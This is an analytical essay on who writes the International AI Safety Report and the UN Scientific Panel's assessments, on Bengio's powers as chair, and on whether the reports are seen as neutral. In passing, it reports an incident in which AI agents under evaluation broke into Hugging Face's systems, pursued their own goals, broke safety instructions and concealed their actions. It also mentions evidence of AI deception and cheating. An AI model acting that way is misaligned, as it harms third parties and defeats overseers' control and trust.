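# Who writes international AI safety assessments, and whether they are seen as neutral

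## The assessments, the three camps and what neutrality means

A scientific assessment is a summary of existing research that a group of experts writes for governments. The experts judge how strong the research is and describe where the field agrees and disagrees. Governments have relied on climate science assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for decades, and since 2023 they have commissioned two series on artificial intelligence. One is the International AI Safety Report, which began at a summit in the United Kingdom. The other comes from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), which has 40 members.

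Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. He is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and has since become one of the best-known researchers warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many people who work on AI do not share his fears, and others think different harms should come first. Whether they trust these assessments depends partly on who else wrote them and partly on what they expect a neutral assessment to be.

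### The International AI Safety Report

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries attending, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, and the British hosts commissioned Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would review and summarise the latest research on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, without adding to it or making policy or regulatory recommendations. Representatives of the participating countries would advise the Chair, and the UK would provide the Secretariat, which handles administration.

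An interim edition came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, credits a team of 96 experts. Later that year the team added a shorter format, the Key Update. Mila quotes the team's explanation that a yearly report cannot keep up because important changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks. The first Key Update appeared in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) Second Key Update, published in November, covers research on how developers manage risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the second full edition, came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

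The second full edition is narrower than the first. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well as more dramatic dangers. For 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covered only "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These are malicious use (scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of human control) and broader effects on labour markets and human autonomy. They say they narrowed the scope because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report complements the work of other bodies, such as the UN Scientific Panel. They also point out that the declaration signed at Bletchley named frontier safety as a concern alongside human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2026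 edition covers frontier safety and leaves most of the other concerns to others. As Chair, Bengio has the final say on scope, writers and wording, so the decision was ultimately his.

As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether a third edition will follow and who would chair it. The last known contract has ended. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's procurement notice *International Resource* (2025) records a £720,000 award to Mila to find and recruit the experts for the 2025/2026 report only, with an estimated end date of 31 March 2026.

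### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN series has a wider scope and more formal backing. The UN General Assembly created the panel behind it by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, its members must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum open to all member states. They may also write shorter thematic briefs on subjects they choose. Their work is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is effectively the same restriction the Bletchley countries placed on the other series, to inform decisions without recommending them.

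The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, including economic implications, human rights and democracy, and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

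The first thematic brief came in between and covered an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September.

The UN members' mandate requires them to report on AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Bengio's other team acknowledges that AI has benefits, but its job is to assess risks and ways of managing them. A reader who thinks AI's dangers already get too much attention could object to that assignment, whoever the authors are.

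### Three camps

Disagreement about AI risk is messier than any map of it, but three camps recur.

Researchers worried about catastrophic risk think that AI could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. They usually worry that people could use AI to do something terrible, such as build a biological weapon, or that AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended and become too capable for humans to correct. Few in this camp say that catastrophe is certain. They argue that some of the possible harms are irreversible, so even a modest probability justifies acting before the evidence is complete. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This camp places the burden of proof on those who say the technology is safe.

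Risk sceptics think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, that the evidence for the risk is poor, or that the risk gets too much attention. They place the burden of proof on those who warn of it. Most accept that AI can do serious damage, and many favour regulating it as other technologies are regulated. Some argue that skill at tests does not easily turn into power over the world, because institutions, physical limits and human opponents get in the way. Others distrust estimates of the chance of extinction because they rest on judgement and have no track record. A third worry is that rules written for speculative dangers may entrench the largest firms and delay real benefits.

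The Hugging Face incident weakened one sceptical argument, that misaligned behaviour turns up only in contrived laboratory tests. Bengio made this point when the brief came out, saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now come together in a real system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave two readings of the incident. The first, more ordinary one was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and safeguards were lagging behind capabilities. The second, which the panel considered graver, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. A sceptic can accept every fact in the case and still think the first reading explains most of what happened.

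Scholars of fairness-focused AI ethics study how AI systems already in use affect people. They work on discrimination in hiring or policing, surveillance, the conditions of workers who label training data, and how to hold companies to account. They tend to begin by asking who has power over a system and whom it harms. Many think that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and some add that it suits the companies because it makes their products sound powerful. This camp also has its own idea of who counts as an expert. The call for contributors to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)*, under the heading "Power, Fracture, Resistance", invites advocates and community members along with researchers and policymakers. Both official series are literature reviews, so they have little room for unpublished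 knowledge.

People can belong to more than one camp. A scholar of algorithmic discrimination may also find extinction scenarios far-fetched, and so be a risk sceptic as well. Another may think that the concentration of power in a few companies harms workers today and makes a catastrophe more likely later. Ressa is also hard to place. Her career has been about press freedom and human rights, yet at the July launch she said that the risks were too high and that "the forces driving AI forward" would not deliver its benefits. People in the first and third camps could both agree with that. A job title or field of study is a poor guide to what an author thinks about catastrophic risk, so any count of camps among the authors must be based on what they have said.

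### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Much of the research on how science reaches decision-makers comes from environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) provides its most widely used framework, and argues that scientific advice is more likely to be effective if it is at once credible, legitimate and salient. Advice is credible if its audience believes the content is scientifically sound, and legitimate if the audience believes the process was fair and included the right people. It is salient, or relevant to users, if it answers a question that somebody has to decide, in time for the decision.

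All three depend on the audience, so the same document can be credible to one group and not to another. A single reader can also think it has one of these qualities but lacks another. For example, a fairness-focused scholar might accept every sentence about cyberattacks in the 2026 edition and still think that the wrong people chose the topics. That objection concerns legitimacy, and better evidence on cyberattacks would not answer it.

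The qualities can also conflict. Including more governments and more kinds of expertise may make a process look fairer, but it takes time, and the final text may be too cautious to be useful. Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, proposed handling this problem for AI with two separate tracks. A UN process would cover a broad range of issues in cycles of several years, and its legitimacy would come from every country taking part. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a faster annual assessment, limited to the risks of advanced AI. The think tank warned against a purely technical, scientist-led process inside the UN, which might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy of universal membership.

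Two tracks now exist, but they do not match the proposal very well. The UN panel's broad subject matter fits the proposal, but the panel reports every year, its members serve in a personal capacity, and governments do not approve its findings. In those respects it looks more like the arrangement the Carnegie Endowment advised against. It is unclear how much legitimacy the panel gains from the UN's name.

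### Four things that "neutral" can mean

Perceived neutrality is an audience's belief that a report's authors did not favour one side. The audience can be wrong about this, but its belief contributes to both credibility and legitimacy. People who call a report neutral, or deny that it is, may mean any of four things.

People who call an assessment neutral may mean that it is independent of governments and firms. Both series have formal protections for this. The 2026 International AI Safety Report states that its writers, led by the Chair, had full discretion over its content. Officials and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, commented on drafts, and the writers chose which comments to use. The United Nations requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and does not review their conclusions. But the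 British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and runs part of its Secretariat from its own AI Security Institute, so the report is not independent by a standard that requires separate funding and staff.

A second meaning of neutrality is balanced membership, which depends on what is being balanced. The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men, who come from all five UN regions, with no more than two of any nationality. The selectors also looked for a mix of disciplines and of developed and developing countries. None of the published criteria concerns candidates' beliefs about catastrophic risk, so the panel could meet them all whether all 40 members agreed with Bengio or none did.

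The third is policy-neutrality, meaning that a report recommends no policy. It is the easiest to check and the one both mandates require. It applies to the report, not to what its authors say elsewhere. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, Bengio argued as a researcher, not as Chair, that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. Official work can also come close to recommending policy. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that keeping AI safe may be becoming a question of collective security, and not only of how companies govern themselves. This is not a recommendation, but it favours some kinds of policy over others.

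The last meaning is fairness in weighing evidence, which is the hardest to verify and probably matters most to a scientist. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, the report's procedures require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree and to present the debate objectively, and they allow it to record dissenting views if the differences persist. In practice, much depends on small choices of wording. Both series describe the problem of making policy before the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues note that acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, and that waiting can leave society exposed. The UN panel's public summary of its preliminary report mentions only the second risk, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late, and a risk sceptic would notice that the first is missing.

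A report can pass one of these tests and fail another. An assessment of AI and biological weapons that described five studies that found a danger, left out four equally good ones that found none, and recommended nothing would be policy-neutral but unfair. If it instead described all nine accurately and then called for a licensing law, it would be fair but no longer policy-neutral. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition is a harder case. Even if it treated every study of cyberattacks fairly, a reader who cares most about discrimination would find no chapter on it, because that topic was left out before any evidence was weighed.

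## How the chair is chosen and what the chair decides

The British government appointed Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report and published rules that give him the final decision on its text. He also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with Ressa. The panel's members elected him to that post, and the resolution that created the panel doesn't give either co-chair the final decision on anything.

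### An appointment and an election

Britain first commissioned Bengio, then agreed with the participating countries that he would stay on as Chair for 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition. Britain would also keep providing the Secretariat until the report found a long-term international home. Other governments therefore had some say in his renewal, though it is unclear how much. The 2024 rules for the report describe the Chair's powers in detail, but not how a chair is selected, how long one serves or who could remove one.

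The UN process had more steps. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the vote on 12 February 2026. The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay voted against it, as did the United States, which had asked for the vote. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine, which had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, could not vote against that nominee alone and abstained.

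At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio, of Canada, and Ressa, of the Philippines, as co-chairs. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Election by peers from every region gives Bengio backing that a British commission could not, which should help with legitimacy. But the members had held their seats for less than three weeks, and Ressa told a General Assembly briefing in June that they had not really known each other (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), so fame may have counted for a lot in the vote.

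### The Chair's powers on paper

The rules for the other series are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Paragraph 17 gives the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the scope of the report, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording of the final version. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers and chairs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments nominate the panel's members.

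The Chair picks the topics, the people who draft the chapters and the prominent researchers who advise them, and then settles the wording. Together, these powers give the Chair more control than an editor who settles the wording but has to work with topics and writers that other people chose. The rules require the Chair to present debates objectively and call for a process that includes experts "across a breadth of views", but nobody outside the process has the job of checking that the Chair has met these standards.

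Accounts differ on who agreed to this arrangement. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the Carnegie Endowment paper that proposed two separate tracks, says that Britain set the procedures unilaterally and gave the Chair full editorial control. The UK government describes the procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be true, since Britain announced the panel's members and the rules on the same day, and the members may have accepted rules they did not negotiate. In that announcement the UK government called the principles "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC, but they leave out the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summary line by line.

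The rules covered only the first two publications, the interim and January 2025 editions, and called for a review before any more. It is unclear what replaced them. The only change listed on the government page containing the rules, the *International AI Safety Report* notice, between February 2024 and July 2025 was a new list of panel members. Planning for the next edition had already ended by July 2025.

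*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its process briefly instead. It explains who reviews drafts and states that the writers and the Chair use feedback "where appropriate", but it does not explain how disputes are settled. The Chair still has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, so the old division of powers probably carried over, but Bengio's final say over the 2026 edition is an inference from earlier rules. The writing team's joint discretion over the content is weak evidence of a move away from one-person control, because the interim edition used almost the same words while paragraph 17 was in force.

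### The Expert Advisory Panel and the Secretariat

The Expert Advisory Panel lets governments take part in the process. The thirty countries invited to Bletchley can each nominate one member, as can the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the UN. The July 2025 membership list in the *International AI Safety Report* notice has 31 names and two vacancies. Going by job titles, 18 members work for governments, public agencies or international organisations, including Canada's chief science adviser and a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Seven are at universities or research institutes, counting the Korean nominee, an engineering professor whose entry has the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently by mistake. Two are company executives, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel in Mexico. The other four work for bodies that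 are harder to classify, such as a Dutch council that advises the government. One vacancy later went to Liming Zhu, a scientist at Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, whom the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names as its representative.

So the panel consists mostly of officials, many with scientific training. Bengio and colleagues count the nominees among "over 100 independent experts", which overstates the independence of people who work for the governments that nominated them. The presence of company staff is also awkward, because Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. Kitano was already on the panel as Japan's nominee, so the exclusion apparently did not apply to people whom governments had picked.

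Official descriptions of the panel's role have become more modest. The UK government's web page for the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described the work as "overseen" by the panel, which was more than the rules allowed. By November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) said that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and did not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach, and the 2026 edition repeats this. Neither document defines "technical", but the natural reading is that nominees could point out errors and missing evidence without committing their governments to anything. This suits governments that want to take part without signing up to the findings, and writers who do not want to look as if they take instructions. Even so, the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries does not include the United States, which still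 had a member in July 2025.

The Secretariat has less formal power than the Chair but handles nearly everything that reaches him. It manages recruitment and advises on which writers to choose. It also collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 14 Secretariat staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government that commissioned the report, and five at Mila, the institute that the Chair founded.

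### A dispute from draft to print

A writer drafts a passage and outside specialists comment on it before the consolidated draft goes to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. They can comment on the draft but not change it, and the writers and the Chair decide which comments to use. A panel member might object, for example, that a passage on losing control of AI is too alarming. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and Secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and the Chair decides if they fail. The panel then sees a near-final version, and a member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

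The rules let only panel members record a disagreement with the report, although writers and senior advisers share credit for it. This seems the wrong way round, since it lets an official publish a dissent but not the researcher who knows the evidence best.

One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used the option in 2024, when he worked for Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder. The interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) contains two notes from him under the heading "Differing views", and none from anyone else. In the first, Seoighe was concerned that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect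 on policymakers.

In his second note, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing the risks. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the absence of these assessments "a significant omission".

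The two objections take up about 150 words near the back, between the Chair's note and the glossary. They are written in the third person and printed without a reply from the Chair. The complaint about tone cites no passages, so a reader cannot check whether it was fair.

The human rights objection seems to have had an effect. After the full edition came out, Seoighe told the Irish technology site Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts on this point and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with it in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. This is one participant's account, and he did not identify the edits, but Bengio's note in the interim edition is some evidence for it. Bengio listed topics that he wanted the next report to treat in more depth, including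 unequal access to AI and the environment, but not human rights, so the push for it probably came from elsewhere.

A change in tone is harder to show. By 2025 Seoighe was describing the report's purpose as asking "what can go wrong?" and did not repeat his complaint.

The first note looks like the work of a risk sceptic and the second like that of a fairness-focused scholar. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that he had acted as a conduit for Irish researchers, including Leavy, so the notes may combine the views of several people. If so, the panel can bring in perspectives that the Chair did not select, provided that a nominee consults other people. It also means that the UK government went too far when it wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. Ireland's nominee influenced the content by persuasion, which is the panel's purpose, although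 governments did not control it.

The gain was also easy to reverse. The narrower 2026 edition leaves human rights largely to other assessments, and Leavy is now a senior adviser, not a writer. A decision about scope can remove content that a panel member argued successfully to include in the previous edition.

### The UN panel's missing rules

Nobody outside the UN Scientific Panel approves its findings. The panel's founding resolution requires members to take part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, and allows them to set up working groups. It does not specify who writes the text, whether members vote or what happens to a minority view. The only task it assigns specifically to the co-chairs is to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

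In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, explained why governments did not give the UN Scientific Panel detailed operating principles. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules of procedure. The UN panel has no such body, and its members had to work out their own methods while writing their first report. On the day they were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

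At the June briefing, Bengio said that members had sorted themselves into seven working groups by ranking their preferences. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text, and any member could join its weekly meetings too. This is close to the opposite of paragraph 17. Bengio did not explain how members settled disagreements that remained after these meetings.

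The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls its content "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It has no equivalent of Seoighe's notes. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that this is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions. They added that unless the panel explains how members ranked the topics, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it is important or because of who was on the panel. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not an opponent of the project.

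Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report may understate the concern of the most worried members, but if some members do not endorse every point, it may go further than they would have gone alone. Without recorded dissents, outsiders cannot tell how many members are in that position.

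The panel's Secretariat also differs from what governments wanted. According to Oweke, they were unwilling to put the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of it and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. Other agencies do supply rapporteurs, but that office now coordinates the Secretariat. Its head, Amandeep Gill, is also the UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel of the other series. The United Nations states that the Secretariat does not direct the scientific work. One real safeguard is that the three staff who help with drafting answer to the panel's members on content. Tucker and colleagues still want a clear firewall because the office has its own policy mandate.

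### For and against a strong chair

An assessment can be produced quickly without a strong chair, although speed is the obvious argument for having one. Bengio's team produced the interim edition in about six months, while an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. But much of that difference comes from how deeply governments are involved in the IPCC's work. The UN Scientific Panel works by consensus, under co-chairs with no formal power over the text, and it published a report four months after its first meeting. That report was preliminary, and most members attended two or three meetings a week to finish it, a pace they may not want to keep up for three years.

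Governments do not approve the UN panel's findings either, so a strong chair is not the only protection from them. A strong chair is more useful for stopping colleagues from diluting findings. If 40 people have to agree, a determined few can soften a finding that the evidence supports. A chair with the final say can keep the finding, print the objection and take responsibility for the result.

The case against giving the Chair these powers is that one person's judgement shapes the whole report, and the 2024 rules make this worse than necessary. The Chair chooses the topics, appoints the writers, runs the panel's meetings and settles panel members' objections, with no appeal. This could tilt a report even if everyone acts in good faith, because the same assumptions would push the scope, the appointments and the wording in the same direction. When the Chair is known for warning about catastrophe,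 sceptical readers will assume that the report overstates the risks. The powers could be divided without adding much time, for example by letting someone else settle the disputes.

I think that objection matters more than the benefits of speed, but the UN's alternative has so far been harder to inspect.

In 2024, anyone could look up who would decide a dispute over the International AI Safety Report and read Ireland's published objections. Readers of the UN panel's report know only that some members may disagree with parts of it, not which members or which parts. The International AI Safety Report was more transparent about disagreement, but its 2026 edition lost some of that advantage because it describes no procedure for disputes and has no section for differing views.

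## A chair known for warning about catastrophe

Bengio's views on catastrophic risk were already public when Britain appointed him. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, he and about two dozen other experts published a short paper on AI's dangers. Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* quotes their call to "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks", so he was asking governments to deal with both present and future harms.

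### Warnings since he became Chair

Bengio kept publishing his views after his appointment as Chair. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, his blog post about the interim edition of May 2024, stresses uncertainty and allows that progress in AI "could plateau at any moment". His next post, "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously", argued against the kind of sceptic whose case he had to present objectively as Chair. That September, he and other prominent scientists signed an open letter warning that losing control of AI, or malicious use of it, could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024).

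In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit funded by philanthropy that aims to develop AI that is safe by design. He is its co-president and scientific director. Leading companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, but LawZero's main project, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, such as that an agent's next action will cause harm, and developers could use it to block actions that look too dangerous. Bengio founded LawZero because he thinks the usual way of building agents is unsafe, so he is committed to that view professionally as well as personally.

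His language was most urgent in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, he called the dangers "real and imminent". He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats, and he wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance. At another UN meeting that month he said it was "almost certain" that some AIs would be smart enough to get through human defences, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). But this assumed that capabilities keep growing and that nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In the Security Council speech he also described the future as uncertain and debated. His position is that the harm could be extreme and that nobody has shown how to prevent it,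 which is weaker than saying it will happen.

### Researcher, Chair and co-chair

Bengio's February 2026 interview with Transformer separates his roles most clearly. The article marks two answers as given as a researcher and not as Chair. He argued for an international agreement, and when asked whether anyone would solve alignment before AI becomes transformative, he replied, "I really don't know." He spoke as Chair when he said that evidence of deception and cheating by AI models was growing and that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging. This division is sensible because he describes the evidence as Chair and gives his views on what countries should do and what might happen next as a researcher.

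Bengio's own views were harder to separate from the UN panel's findings at the launch of its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report's executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio used almost the same sentence at the launch, according to the UN's automatic transcript, so he was reporting what the panel had agreed. The UN press release (2026) attributed a stronger claim to him as co-chair, that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The executive summary makes the narrower point that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, which an agent can fail to do without causing a catastrophe.

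Olivia Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters the same day, attributed the warning about catastrophic harm to the whole panel of 40 experts. The wording was Bengio's, though many members may well agree with it.

Bengio also mixed his roles within a single answer. When a journalist asked about urgency, he described a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and each version designs a better successor. He said that "as a researcher" he was agnostic about whether this would happen, but moments later he said, "my role is to raise a warning here". Raising a warning is a different job from summarising evidence, and he didn't explain which role he meant. Yet at the same event he explained well why the panel makes no recommendations. He said that facts and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the facts.

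The Security Council speech is a harder case because Bengio did not mention the panel in it, but others identified him by his role there. He published the speech on his personal website. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) both introduced him as the panel's co-chair. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) called him the panel's "vice-chair" and listed no other role. A year earlier, before the panel had members, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had described him as a professor and co-president of LawZero.

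In September 2026, two days after the panel published its brief on loss of control, a casual reader could easily have concluded that the UN's scientists wanted frontier AI licensed. The panel is not allowed to recommend licensing or any other policy. Bengio could have reduced the confusion by saying that he spoke for himself. Ressa did this at the July launch, when she described a remark about citizens putting pressure on governments as "me speaking not as a panel chair".

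### Where a chair's view could enter a report

A chair's views could affect a report's scope, the choice of writers, the framing of the evidence, and any text the chair signs. Scope probably matters most for the International AI Safety Report, because the Chair has the final say on scope and the 2026 edition concentrates on the risks that worry Bengio. Bengio and colleagues list two "Advisers to the Chair" for February to July 2025: Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, who had been lead writer of the 2025 edition, and Sören Mindermann of Mila, who had been its scientific lead. If the team chose the topics and approached writers in those months, as seems likely, Bengio planned the new edition with advisers who had helped lead the previous one. That helps with continuity but is a poor way to find out what the previous edition got wrong.

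The co-chairs of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have no such power. Still, the panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control, although Ressa had said in July that members had discussed one on children. The Hugging Face incident explains this choice at least as well as Bengio's preferences do. The panel was also careful about what the incident showed, neither predicting a severe loss of control nor treating the uncertainty as reassuring.

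The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* shows little sign of Bengio's influence in its framing, where one would expect it to be easiest to see. The executive summary records a broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. It then reports that some experts thought loss of control implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. A risk sceptic could accept that as a fair description of the debate.

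Bengio's own presentations of the findings give stronger warnings than the report does. AFP's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reported that when he introduced the 2025 edition in Paris, he spoke of his fear that humans could lose control of AI systems. His blog post on the interim edition includes among its "main takeaways" that societies should use their power to shape AI "as soon as possible". The closest passage in the January 2025 key findings says only that the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's future, without adding that this is urgent.

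### The Chair's note on o3

The 2025 edition also contains a note of about two pages by Bengio alone, placed before the key findings. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model called o3, and Bengio added the note to discuss them.

He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some tests it beat many, but not all, human experts. It had also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He inferred that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. His main reason was inference scaling, or giving a model more computing power for each problem. This made models more expensive to run, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just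 shown with its R1 model that researchers could bring the costs down. He thought these trends could have "profound implications for AI risks", including cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control.

Bengio included substantial caveats. He pointed out that nothing was publicly known about how o3 performed on real-world tasks, and that its abilities could also help people defend against misuse. He found no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

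Most of the note's points were already in the report. The executive summary described inference scaling and its promise, and the key findings allowed for progress "from slow to extremely rapid". Bengio added evidence for the fast end of that range and did not discuss the slow end. He also told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed its risks. Daggers beside three of the key findings refer readers to his note, so one person's addition qualified conclusions to which 96 people had contributed. He closed by advising researchers, though not governments, to make research on the safety implications of these trends an "urgent priority" for the coming weeks and months.

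The note's weakest part is its evidence, because OpenAI had supplied the results and had not yet released the model. But later results supported the inference. On FrontierMath, one of the tests in the note's chart, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations report. A chair with no fear of catastrophe could have written much the same note, and without it the report would have been out of date on the day it appeared. The Key Updates that began later in 2025 are a better way to keep the report current, because a team writes them.

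### Salvaggio's objection to the UN definition

Eryk Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) makes the most direct claim that Bengio's views shaped an official text. Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, published it on 16 July, two weeks after the preliminary report. He argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, presenting what he calls "the system from nowhere", and that Bengio's focus on existential risk "is present in this definition". He thinks treating AI as an independent actor suits both those who fear it and the companies that sell it, because it draws attention to what the system can do and away from who designed it.

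His evidence is a comparison of four official definitions. They differ most in what they say about a system's objectives and its autonomy.

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | systems "vary" in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | systems are "designed to operate" with it |
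| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | none mentioned | systems have "varying degrees" of it |

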